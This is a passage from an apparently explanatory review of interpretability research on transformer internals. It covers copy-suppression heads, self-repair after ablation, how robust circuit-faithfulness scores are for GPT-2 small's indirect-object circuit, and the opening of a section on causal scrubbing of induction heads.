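It is also unclear why training produces such a head. The hedging idea from 2022 has some support. L10H7 reduces the model's overconfidence more than any other head, and removing its direct effect makes GPT-2 small underconfident overall. But this effect on confidence could be a by-product. The head may have formed to correct indiscriminate copying by earlier layers, or to offset a tendency to repeat the current word that arises when a model shares one matrix between input and output. The last explanation can't account for every such head, since similar heads occur in models that don't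 share the matrix.

### Copy suppression in other models

McDougall and colleagues repeated the attention-matrix test on every head in GPT-2 medium. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that pushed hardest against the right name. They also found copy-suppressing heads in the Pythia models, though with weaker effects. The 2024 version of the paper includes results for Meta's open Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Some Llama-2 heads suppress copying on general text, but each has a much smaller direct effect, perhaps because larger models spread the suppression over more heads. Certain heads suppress copied words on web text but not on repeated random sequences, and others do the reverse. On the Mary-and-John task, the researchers found no clear division in Llama-2 between heads that help and heads that hurt, and concluded that these models probably perform the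 task differently. These differences limit how far the findings about L10H7 generalise.

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a head in a small list-sorting model that lowers the scores of the tokens it attends to. Copy suppression, by definition, starts with an earlier prediction, but this head can't be reacting to one because it has no access to the copying head's output. It seems instead to make small adjustments to the copying head's result.

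*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) examines prompts that demonstrate a task with labelled examples, and separates heads that support the answer from "cancellers" that work against it. In 20 of 27 cases, a canceller's effect came mainly from the content of the examples and the question. This is further evidence that negative heads occur in more than one task, but it does not establish copy suppression, which would require showing that the cancellers respond to an earlier prediction.

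The most detailed recent work concerns how suppression develops. McDougall and colleagues had proposed testing the indiscriminate-copying theory by checking whether negative heads form when copying emerges elsewhere in the model. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) traced the Mary-and-John task through the training of three Pythia models. All three prefer the repeated name, "John", for a period early in training. In the 160-million-parameter model, accuracy falls to 32%, well below chance. By then a set of heads is already copying the repeated name to the output, but the head that will later do most to suppress that name gives less than 1% of its attention to the name's second occurrence. A thousand training steps later, it gives 85% of its attention there, and accuracy is recovering.

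To check that this head contributes to the recovery, Dahiya and Blondin copied its fully trained weights into the early model and changed nothing else. The average logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, closing 35% of the gap to its final value. In the two larger models, the same change closed 68% and 41% of the gap.

This order of events fits the theory that suppression develops to correct copying, but the Pythia heads may not be the same kind of head as L10H7. They help with the task by making the wrong name less likely. Dahiya and Blondin also selected them for being helpful, so they would have missed a head that makes the right name less likely. In the finished 160-million-parameter model, the suppressing head still gives 93% of its attention to the second "John", although the model strongly favours "Mary". The head could be responding to an earlier prediction of "John" that later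 layers overrule, or detecting the repetition directly. Its attention and output are consistent with either. Dahiya and Blondin don't claim that different models share one circuit, and they don't know why copying develops first. They suggest changing the training data, or interfering with copying during training, to see what happens to suppression.

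## Why do other heads take over when the main ones are removed?

Wang and colleagues found that ablating all three name movers lowers GPT-2 small's logit difference by only 5%, partly because the backup heads begin to copy the right name. Yet in the intact model, the name movers do more than any other heads to raise that name's logit directly. The drop after removing them is therefore a poor measure of how much they contributed.

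Suppose head A directly adds 2.0 to a logit difference of 3.5. If nothing else changed, ablating it would leave 1.5. If the logit difference is instead 2.7 after ablation, it has fallen by only 0.8, and something later in the model has made up the other 1.2. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in the output minus the change in the head's direct effect, which here is −0.8 − (−2.0) = 1.2.

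The missing 1.2 could come from a backup head that contributes nothing in the intact model and 1.2 once A is ablated. It could also come from a negative head that responds to A's output, subtracting 1.2 in the intact model and nothing once A is ablated. Ablating A leaves 2.7 in both cases, but ablating the other head in the intact model would distinguish them, because the score would rise to 4.7 if that head is negative and stay the same if it is a backup. The 0.8 drop from ablating A understates what A does in the intact model if the other head is a backup, but is arguably a fair measure of A's effect if the other head is negative, since the model then cancels the rest of A's contribution every time it runs.

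### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues didn't know whether compensation occurred outside their own task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated all the attention heads in a layer at once, replacing the heads' outputs with those from other prompts, and compared every layer's direct effect on the model's top answer before and after.

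"The Hydra Effect" describes main examples in which attention layer 20 contributed more after an earlier attention layer was removed, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The effect is named after the monster that grew new heads, though according to a footnote the repair is usually only partial. Late MLP layers also compensated. They had been lowering the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted that answer was gone. For ablations in the middle of the network, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

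Attention layers provided more of the compensation when early layers were ablated, but by layer 23 of 32 nearly all of it came from the MLP layers. Compensation was also most regular at layer 23, where a straight-line fit to the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance. So the most predictable compensation in this model came mostly from MLP layers suppressing the answer less, rather than from other heads taking over.

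### Where the 39% comes from

McDougall and colleagues measured both kinds of compensation in GPT-2 small. They recorded each later component's contribution to the logit difference before (x) and after (y) ablating the three name movers on Mary-and-John sentences. A component's share of the self-repair is its y − x divided by the sum of y − x over all later components.

The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, together had a 39% share. With no copied "Mary" to suppress, they stopped counteracting the name movers rather than taking over their function.

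The backup heads contributed little before the ablation and began to help after it. McDougall and colleagues used the weights to work out how the name movers' output affects where later heads attend. When the name movers copy "Mary", negative heads attend to "Mary" more and backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers therefore lets the backup heads attend to "Mary" more, and they raise the logit of whatever name they attend to.

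It is less clear which part of the name movers' output suppresses the backup heads. When McDougall and colleagues removed the residual stream direction that raises the logit of "Mary" from the signal reaching the later heads' queries, most backup heads behaved much as before, even though the negative heads respond partly to that direction. Some other part of the signal must matter more, but they did not identify it.

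The negative heads also compensate for each other. Head 11.10 suppresses a word less if head 10.7 has already suppressed it, so ablating 10.7 often makes 11.10 suppress the word more strongly. Ablation can therefore understate the influence of heads that make the answer less likely, as well as those that make it more likely.

### A rescaling step and a few neurons

Rushing and Nanda extended the measurements to ordinary text. They ablated single heads in several model families, using a million tokens for most of the smaller models. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually partial and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the compensation was larger than the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear explanation.

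One surprising result was that some heads in the very last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, although no other head or MLP layer comes after them. The only remaining step is the final layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. If a head's output points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream shorter. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that is left. With S as the divisor before the ablation and S′ as the divisor after it, the change in the right token's logit is

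Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δdirect effect

Even a tiny change in the divisor matters because it rescales the whole logit. If a token has a logit of 15, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on it, and ablating that head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02, then the rescaling adds 0.30 and the loss of the head subtracts 0.51. The logit therefore falls by only 0.21, even with no change in the other components' outputs.

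The size of this effect depends on the ablation method. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio S/S′ was above 1 for 91% of those tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across many layers and models, they estimate that LayerNorm makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on such tokens, though they offer this figure only as a rough indication. They also describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. For head A in the invented example, 30% of the direct effect would be 0.6, or half the repair, while 30% of the repair would be 0.36.

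Individual neurons in the last MLP layer provided another part of the compensation. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before that layer in Pythia-160M and looked for the neuron that compensated most on each token. Typically, this neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation, although the layer as a whole was raising it. They call this reduction anti-erasure.

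In Llama-7B, an open model from Meta, the last MLP layer has 11,008 neurons. On the tokens where the ablated head mattered most, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But the neurons that compensate vary from token to token. In the Pythia test, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that, besides the few neurons that change a lot, about 40% of the layer's neurons change slightly in ways that mostly cancel out.

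### Did training produce backups on purpose?

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages it to develop spares. GPT-2 was trained with dropout. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained without dropout, and they say that this disproves the hypothesis. Their result shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, but dropout could still have played a part in GPT-2 small. Training the same model without it would test this.

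McGrath and colleagues found it puzzling that a model would devote parameters to surviving damage that never happens in use. They speculate that training may occasionally break components by accident, creating a "natural dropout" that favors robustness. The negative heads and LayerNorm don't require this explanation, because both do their ordinary work in the intact model and compensate only as a side effect. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models learned self-repair for its own sake. After finding the LayerNorm effect, they warned that many other cases might be by-products of the unnatural states that ablation creates.

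The backup heads' behavior looks more like something the model learned, though its purpose may not be to replace missing heads. On more general text, Rushing and Nanda found that some backup heads move names even when no heads have been removed. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to move names. They suggest that both groups respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and that the name movers usually remove this signal before the backup heads read it.

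This would fit the iterative inference hypothesis, on which the residual stream holds a draft of the final prediction and each layer corrects its remaining errors. If one head fails to do a job, a later head can still do it. The evidence is mixed. Feeding an earlier stream to the backup heads is itself a drastic intervention, equivalent to deleting everything in between. Previous-token and induction heads also don't seem to have replacements, although Rushing and Nanda call this observation anecdotal. Still, if the backup heads regularly move names in other kinds of sentence, "backup" describes their role in only one kind and is a misleading name for what they do in general.

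*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that layers often counteract each other without any ablation. In five of the seven model families studied, each layer tended to write a vector partly opposed to what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. The pattern was absent in the open model OLMo 7B 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%, so the model learned it.

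When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer's output pointed partly in the same direction as the missing vector. This suggests that a tendency to correct the previous layer could also produce compensation after an ablation, though they caution that the response to complete removal may have a different cause. This tendency can't explain GPT-2 small's backup heads, because GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi were the two model families without the pattern. The researchers point out that both families use dropout, which might be why. If so, dropout would be associated with less correction between layers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that dropout teaches models to compensate.

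### Switched on, or already there?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested whether compensating components switch on after damage or respond in proportion to it. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish these possibilities because it compares only two states, so they adjusted a component's output gradually. In GPT-2 small, they used pairs of Mary-and-John sentences with the two names exchanged, and moved the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 from their values on one sentence towards their values on the other. The setting, λ, is 1 for the original output, 0 for the halfway point and −1 for the output on the other sentence.

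A head that switched on only after the signal had gone would show a flat response followed by a rise. For seven of the ten later heads they tested, the response was close to a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is the head's contribution at the halfway point, and γ measures how strongly it responds to the name movers. All seven heads had a negative γ, so they contributed more to the right answer as the name movers' signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these heads were already counteracting the name movers in the intact model, and that ablation only removes the signal they were counteracting.

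The case is strongest for head 10.7, whose γ of −0.89 was seven times as large as the next. It is much weaker for the four backup heads that most resemble name movers. One of them, 9.0, is in the same layer as the two name movers and so can't respond to them. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 showed no measurable response, and 10.10 had a γ of only −0.02. All ten heads passed the test when the reference values were chosen differently, so the result for the weaker heads depends on that choice.

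A negative γ also doesn't mean that a head pushes against the right answer in the intact model. A head that contributes 0 at λ = 1 and 0.05 at λ = 0 has a γ of −0.05, which can be described equally well as the name movers restraining the head or the head balancing them. The straight line is evidence against a special mechanism that detects damage. This agrees with McDougall and colleagues' finding that name movers reduce the backup heads' attention to names during ordinary runs.

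Head 11.10 was an exception because its contribution first fell and then rose as the signal weakened. Its response became linear when Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 together with the name movers. Much of what 11.10 does evidently depends on how much 10.7 has already suppressed, as earlier ablations of 10.7 had suggested.

Most of the study concerned four larger models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judging whether statements were true or false. Of 81 components downstream of the main ones, 68 responded roughly linearly. Of those 68, 52 counteracted the main components and 16 reinforced them. This ratio may not hold more widely, because Ahmad and colleagues had selected components whose weights were linked to words for truth and falsehood. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because replacing a signal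 with its opposite doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream as removing it does.

### How self-repair distorts rankings

Researchers often rank components by how much damage their removal causes. Suppose head C adds 1.0 to the logit difference and nothing compensates for its loss. Ablating C lowers the logit difference by 1.0 and ablating A lowers it by 0.8, so C ranks higher even though A contributes twice as much directly. McGrath and colleagues found that ablation damage and direct effect disagreed in this way throughout most of the Chinchilla model. For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer caused less damage than its direct effect would suggest. They had expected at least as much, since ablation should also disrupt later layers. Outside the late layers, the two measures were only weakly correlated.

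They discovered the problem while working on an automated method that ablates components one after another. Each ablation can change what the remaining components do, so later measurements describe a model that is already compensating. Removing components one at a time can also hide duplication. In Pythia-14M, *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined two heads in the same layer that help the model tell which meaning of an ambiguous word is intended. At training step 2,000, ablating both did far more damage than ablating either one. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so neither could have reacted to the loss of the other, and the result showed overlap rather than self-repair. By the end of training, ablating one of them did nearly as much damage as ablating both.

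Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about what this means for finding circuits. A circuit search only has to decide whether a component belongs, and a few components usually matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out after partial repair. Borderline components are more likely to be wrongly included or left out. Repair can also be nearly complete on a narrow task. Removing the name movers caused a loss of only 5%, so someone relying on ablation alone might have missed the most important heads.

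Researchers can reduce the distortion by also measuring direct effects, as Wang and colleagues did with path patching. Rushing and Nanda also recommend avoiding zero ablation, or keeping the LayerNorm divisor at its original value. But the choice of replacement value remains a problem. If an activation is 3 on one sentence and 1 on its partner, setting it to 0 pushes it past the partner's value, to a λ of −2, instead of just removing the difference between them.

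Ahmad and colleagues found that mean ablation also has this problem, more for some heads than others. For the name movers, the average was close to the neutral halfway point overall, but on individual sentence pairs it fell outside the range between the two natural values 8% of the time for head 9.9 and 40% of the time for head 9.6. A difference in measured importance between these two heads could therefore partly reflect how severely mean ablation disturbed each one.

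## Does the indirect-object circuit hold on other prompts, measures and model errors?

The choice of replacement value affects the score of a whole circuit as well as the apparent importance of single heads. Wang and colleagues found that their 26 heads recover 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference, but this figure depends on the particular way they ablated everything else. Later researchers tested the same circuit with other ablations or prompts, or checked whether it gets the same sentences wrong as the model.

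### One circuit, many scores

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that anyone testing a circuit has to make, such as what to replace an ablated activation with. It compares seven published circuit studies, no two of which made the same six choices.

One choice is whether to ablate heads or connections. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it as a set of heads. Ablating only the heads outside the circuit still lets the heads inside it influence one another through connections that the circuit leaves out. Ablating connections prevents this, so it tests the 2022 claim more closely. It also gave substantially higher scores. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections and respected the token positions in the circuit's specification, the median score was well over 100%, which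 means that the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

Ignoring the token positions consistently lowered the score. Replacing activations with those from a single sentence about three unrelated people gave lower scores than using averages over 100 such sentences, although the difference was statistically significant only when whole heads were ablated. Some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one.

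Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven reference sentences per template, and Miller and colleagues found that larger reference sets steadily raised the score.

The circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.2 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 93%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first (80% and 200%) and then averaging gives 140%. The second method also gave much higher figures on the real data.

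The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. A few scores run to tens of thousands of percent, but these extremes are not very informative because the divisor is the model's own logit difference, which is sometimes close to zero. The spread of the middle half of the scores, which can reach 50 percentage points, is more worrying.

Two later studies, *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), rebuilt the circuit and again got different scores.

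| Test of the 26 heads | Replacement for everything else | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Averages over about 7 sentences per template | 87% |
| Nainani and colleagues | Averages | 90% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Averages over 128 sentences per template | 96% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Constants fitted to keep the output close to the model's | 91% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Activations from one other sentence | 64% |

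Zhang and colleagues subtract an empty circuit's score from both the circuit's score and the model's score before dividing, so their figures aren't strictly comparable with the first two. But the three figures that use their formula span 32 percentage points for the same heads in the same model.

Zhang and colleagues also tested circuits that automated methods had found for this task. When averages replaced the activations outside the circuit, two of these circuits scored 117% and 149%. A circuit can outscore the full model because some of the model's components lower the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. If the helpful components add 5.0 to the logit difference and the others subtract 1.5, the full model scores 3.5, and a circuit with only the helpful ones scores 5.0, or 143%. A faithful circuit has to match the model, so 143% is as bad as 57%, since both are 43 points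 away from 100%.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. Averages over sentences with other names preserve the information that a name should come next, so the circuit can leave out the components that compute it. Zero ablation erases that information, so the circuit has to include those components.

Whether a connection looks necessary can depend on the ablation method, as tests on tiny transformers show. The weights of these transformers come from a known program instead of training. In one of them, an attention head uses only the positions of the input tokens. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling leaves them intact and the connection from the input to that head looks unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the positions, so the same connection looks essential. Neither result is wrong about the program.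 For the Mary-and-John task, a score such as 87% is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the ablation that produced it.

### What automated searches leave out

An algorithm that searches for the circuit can also check the list of 26 heads. Conmy and colleagues' method, ACDC, starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. It replaces the activation on each connection with its value on a sentence with unrelated names. ACDC deletes the connection if this raises the KL divergence from the full model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold.

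In the circuit that Conmy and colleagues present for the Mary-and-John task, every head that ACDC kept is one of the 26 in the published circuit. That is good evidence that these heads matter, since 118 of the model's 144 heads are not in that circuit. But ACDC found only part of the published circuit and tended to miss the negative name movers.

When the algorithm is set to maximise the logit difference, removing the negative heads improves its score, because these heads lower the right name's logit. KL divergence does penalise their removal, but the algorithm still kept them only at very small thresholds, where it also kept many other connections.

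Conmy and colleagues found that an obvious remedy, aiming for the model's logit difference instead of the highest possible one, was unstable. During one run of an early version of ACDC, the partial circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with about 3.55 for the model. Whenever the partial circuit's logit difference is above the target, deleting a helpful component brings it closer, so the algorithm discards components it would otherwise have kept. The result then depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the components.

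Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC recovered the connections in the published 2022 circuit, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is roughly chance. ACDC scored 0.87 with KL divergence and resampled activations, 0.59 when it optimised the logit difference instead, and 0.54 with KL divergence and zero ablation. Its apparent agreement with the circuit therefore depends heavily on the settings.

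Faster search methods can miss other classes of head. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the importance of each connection instead of ablating them one at a time. According to *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025), this method loses some of the S-inhibition heads when it discards about 94% of the connections. These heads are critical to the task, but each gets a low score on its own. The paper's hybrid method uses attribution only for a lenient first pass, then makes the finer selection with a slower pruning method. It keeps all four S-inhibition heads.

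These searches omit some heads because of how the search works, so a head's absence from an automated circuit is weak evidence that Wang and colleagues were wrong to include it.

### When both names occur twice

Wang and colleagues showed that GPT-2 small makes more mistakes when an extra sentence repeats the right name, but they did not run their circuit on such prompts. Nainani and colleagues later ran it on prompts of this kind. One set put the sentence "Mary was happy" between the two halves of the usual prompt, so that "Mary" appeared twice. Another also added "Mary sat on a bench", so that "Mary" appeared three times. The published algorithm should fail on both sets.

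They tested 200 prompts of each kind and measured the average logit difference between "Mary" and "John". The last column is for a revised circuit they built afterwards.

| Occurrences of the right name | Full model | 2022 circuit | Revised circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The model's logit difference in favor of the right name shrank with each repetition, while the circuit's stayed large. With three occurrences, the circuit's was 2.6 times the model's. The circuit chose the right name almost every time on prompts that its algorithm should not be able to solve.

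(Nainani and colleagues also write that the model favours the right name about 89% of the time when it occurs twice. This appears to be the probability implied by an average logit difference of about 2.1, and not a count of prompts. Wang and colleagues did count, and on similar prompts the model preferred the right name about 77% of the time.)

The circuit's success comes from how Wang and colleagues specified it. They included the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John", because no other name occurred twice in their sentences. Testing the circuit replaces these heads' outputs at all other positions with averages. On the new prompts, the heads also detect a repeat at the second "Mary", but the averaging removes that information. The S-inhibition heads then receive a repeat signal only for "John", so they always turn the name movers' attention away from "John".

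Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after the label for the second occurrence of the subject. The test causes it, because the experimenter's choice of which position to leave intact in effect gives away the answer. It does not happen in the full model. It made no difference on the original prompts, because "John" was the only repeated name.

They traced the effect through duplicate-token head 3.0, induction heads 5.5 and 5.9, and S-inhibition head 8.6. In the full model, each of these heads responds about equally to the two repeated names. In the circuit, each responds more strongly to the repeated "John", and head 8.6 responds more than twice as strongly. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still tends to answer correctly.

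Nainani and colleagues built the revised circuit for two occurrences of "Mary" by restoring ten connections that carry information from the second "Mary" into the duplicate-token and previous-token heads. They restored twenty connections for three occurrences, and added no heads in either case. When they repeated the 2022 path-patching search on the new prompts, the same name movers and S-inhibition heads stood out, and no other head had a large enough effect to be included with them.

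The revision shrinks the gap between circuit and model from 1.95 to 0.25 with three occurrences, but only from 0.60 to 0.50 with two. With two occurrences, the circuit also goes from too high to too low.

It is still unclear how the model chooses between two repeated names. Both the model and the revised circuit do better when the right name comes first in the prompt. Nainani and colleagues suspect that this is due to previous-token head 2.2, which responds mainly to whichever name came first. But in the original account of the circuit, a head that marks the first "Mary" should help later heads recognise "Mary" as a repeat and suppress it, which would make performance worse when "Mary" is the right name. The evidence for this head's role is mostly its attention pattern, and Nainani and colleagues leave a detailed study to others.

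Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This is fair for the heads, which seem to do the same jobs on the new prompts, but the circuit as published does not generalise, because it behaves very differently from the model on those prompts. Wang and colleagues never claimed to explain prompts with two repeated names, so it is fairest to call their circuit limited in scope. Their three-step algorithm is also too simple a summary of what the heads do, since the model evidently weighs one repeated name against the other.

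### Does the circuit make the model's mistakes?

GPT-2 small makes so few mistakes on the original kind of prompt that a circuit can fail to reproduce any of them and still score almost perfectly. In a pool of 100,000 prompts that Zhang and colleagues generated from the 15 templates, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on only 884. A circuit that always chose the right name would therefore match the model on 99.1% of the prompts.

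Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately on the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong. They tested the circuit on all 884 errors and on 10,000 of the correct cases, using averages as the replacement. The 2022 circuit matched the model's choice on 99.5% of the correct cases but on only 15.2% of the errors. On the other errors, the circuit picked the right name.

Circuits from three automated methods had the same weakness, reproducing between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors. This is more surprising because those methods were meant to match the model's full output distribution, including its mistakes. The best of them kept 6,498 connections, while the other two kept between 256 and 402.

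Resampled activations raised the 2022 circuit's agreement on errors to 40.6%, but its agreement on correct cases fell to 91.2%. Part of the apparent gain probably comes from the circuit making more mistakes.

The circuit agrees with the model far less often on the model's errors than on its correct answers, and close calls explain very little of this gap. Any approximation might tip a close call the other way, so Zhang and colleagues paired 805 of the errors with correct cases in which the model's preference was about equally strong. The circuit agreed with the model on 94.9% of these correct cases and 14.8% of the errors.

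The rarity of errors is only part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues reran ACDC on this task and gave the errors half the total weight in its objective. The resulting circuit reproduced 37.0% of the errors, up from 9.3%, but agreement on correct cases fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

Adding heads to the 2022 circuit worked better. A search over 3,574 combinations of a head and a token position selected 63. On 26,000 new prompts, the model made 225 errors, of which the extended circuit reproduced 75.1%, compared with 14.2% for the original. Agreement on correct cases fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Because correct cases are so common, that small drop amounts to 106 cases, which offsets most of the 137 additional errors reproduced.

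Two controls suggest that the choice of additions mattered. In the first, random extensions with a similar structure reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors. The second shifted the original circuit's scores towards the repeated name until that circuit matched the extended one on correct cases. This reproduced only 20.4% of the errors, so a general bias towards the wrong name can't account for the improvement.

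Zhang and colleagues then studied how the additions produced the 137 newly recovered errors. One example begins "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", where the model wrongly prefers "Courtney". The added heads carry information about the object, here "bone", which changes what the S-inhibition heads pass on. When the researchers copied the changed S-inhibition signal into the name movers' queries in the original circuit, that circuit reproduced the model's mistake on 120 of the 137 prompts.

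Zhang and colleagues also replaced the information from the object word with information from "snack", without changing the prompt. This restored the right answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed during the replacement, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object word therefore influences which name the model predicts, in large part through the S-inhibition heads. They don't know which property of the word is responsible.

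A smaller effect begins at the correct name, where five heads in the first layer, including duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 0.10, change how the model represents that name. The name movers then attend to it less, and the negative name movers attend to it more. Copying only the changed keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

These results add to the original paper's evidence that the circuit is incomplete. The heads Wang and colleagues named take part in the mistakes, but the circuit leaves out inputs that cause them. The extended circuit is also incomplete, since it misses a quarter of the errors. On another 5,200 prompts, it lost 0.85 percentage points of agreement on correct cases, more than the half-point limit Zhang and colleagues had set.

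The number of mistakes to explain also depends on how researchers score the model. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of its prompts right. Zhang and colleagues report more than 99%, but they check only whether the right name outscores the other name. The lower figure may come from a stricter rule, such as requiring the right name to outscore every other token. If so, in most of the extra failures the model would predict something other than a name, and Wang and colleagues did not design their circuit to explain those failures.

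### Two name orders

Wang and colleagues mixed sentences that begin "When Mary and John" with sentences that begin "When John and Mary" and described one circuit for both. Miller and colleagues found that this circuit consistently recovers more of the model's logit difference when the repeated name, "John", comes first.

The two orders may involve different mechanisms inside the same heads. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders and transcoders to break the computation into features. They compared one sentence in each order, both with "Mary" as the answer, and found that the important heads were the same but the features were completely different.

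When the sentence begins "When John and Mary", a feature marks "Mary" as a name that follows "and", and the name movers use this feature to find "Mary". In a sentence that begins "When Mary and John", the same method would pick out "John", but the repeated "John" suppresses the search for a name after "and", and the model relies on a feature that marks "Mary" as a likely main topic of the text. Ge and colleagues call this interpretation non-rigorous and acknowledge that it may not apply to other inputs. Their list of matching heads also includes 7.6, 3.2 and 4.1, none of which is among the 26 (4.1 may be a typo for 4.11).

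*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) supports part of this account. When the repeated name, "John", comes after "and", the S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to the name in that position, as their label suggests. When "John" comes before "and", they instead increase attention to the name after "and", which is the right answer, "Mary". Both changes move attention from "John" to "Mary", but the label "S-inhibition" fits the second case less well.

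In 2022, Wang and colleagues thought that the position signal mostly encoded the distance between the two occurrences of "John", though they had little evidence for it. The newer work suggests that the signal at least partly encodes whether the repeated name comes before or after "and". An average over both orders would hide this difference.

### Reuse in another task and other models

Other results support the 2022 account. Wang and colleagues' preliminary look at GPT-2 medium had suggested a mechanism more complicated than name movers. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied that model more closely and found largely the same circuit. They then examined a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and gives the colour of one of them. The circuits for the two tasks shared about 78% of their heads.

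GPT-2 medium is only 49.6% accurate on the colour task. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads in the middle layers to behave more as they do on the Mary-and-John task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This supports the idea that the heads have general roles, because the researchers used what they knew about one task to correct errors in another.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked the circuits for this task and several others during the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Similar types of component appeared after similar amounts of training text, whatever the model's size. Later in training, different heads sometimes took over a role while the overall algorithm stayed the same. Circuit size varied considerably, even when the algorithm did not. These findings suggest that the types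 of component Wang and colleagues described also occur outside GPT-2 small, but they can't show whether the list of 26 heads for that model is complete.

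## How much of induction did the standard account explain under causal scrubbing?

In 2022, Redwood Research used a small transformer to test the usual explanation of how induction heads work, and found that it accounted for about a third of what the heads contribute. A model that does induction predicts the token [B] after [A] if [A] was followed by [B] earlier in the text. Anthropic's researchers have linked induction heads to in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Four of the heads in the indirect-object circuit are induction heads, a label Wang and colleagues took from earlier work at Anthropic.

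### Two heads and three inputs

Suppose a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs". The surname consists of three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley", so the next token should be "ley".

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues summarise the account that Elhage and colleagues gave in 2021. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from the first "ley" to the "urs" before it and writes a record of that preceding token to the residual stream at "ley". In a later layer, an induction head at the second "urs" computes a query that matches this record, so it attends to "ley". It then copies "ley" to the output, raising its logit. The mechanism needs two layers because the induction head uses the earlier head's record to locate the right position.

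The account therefore specifies the source of each of the induction head's inputs:

- its query comes directly from the current token, the second "urs";
- its keys come from the previous-token head;
- its values come directly from the tokens it reads, such as "ley".

"Directly" here means through the residual stream, without passing through any other head. Elhage and colleagues noted that more complex mechanisms were possible, so this is the simplest version of their account.

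### How causal scrubbing works

Redwood developed causal scrubbing because researchers had been improvising a new experiment to check each explanation. In *Causal scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022), a hypothesis consists of a diagram of the model's computation, a simpler diagram of what the researchers think it computes, and a mapping between the two. If the hypothesis is right, swapping certain activations should not change the model's performance, so the method swaps them and checks whether performance stays the same.

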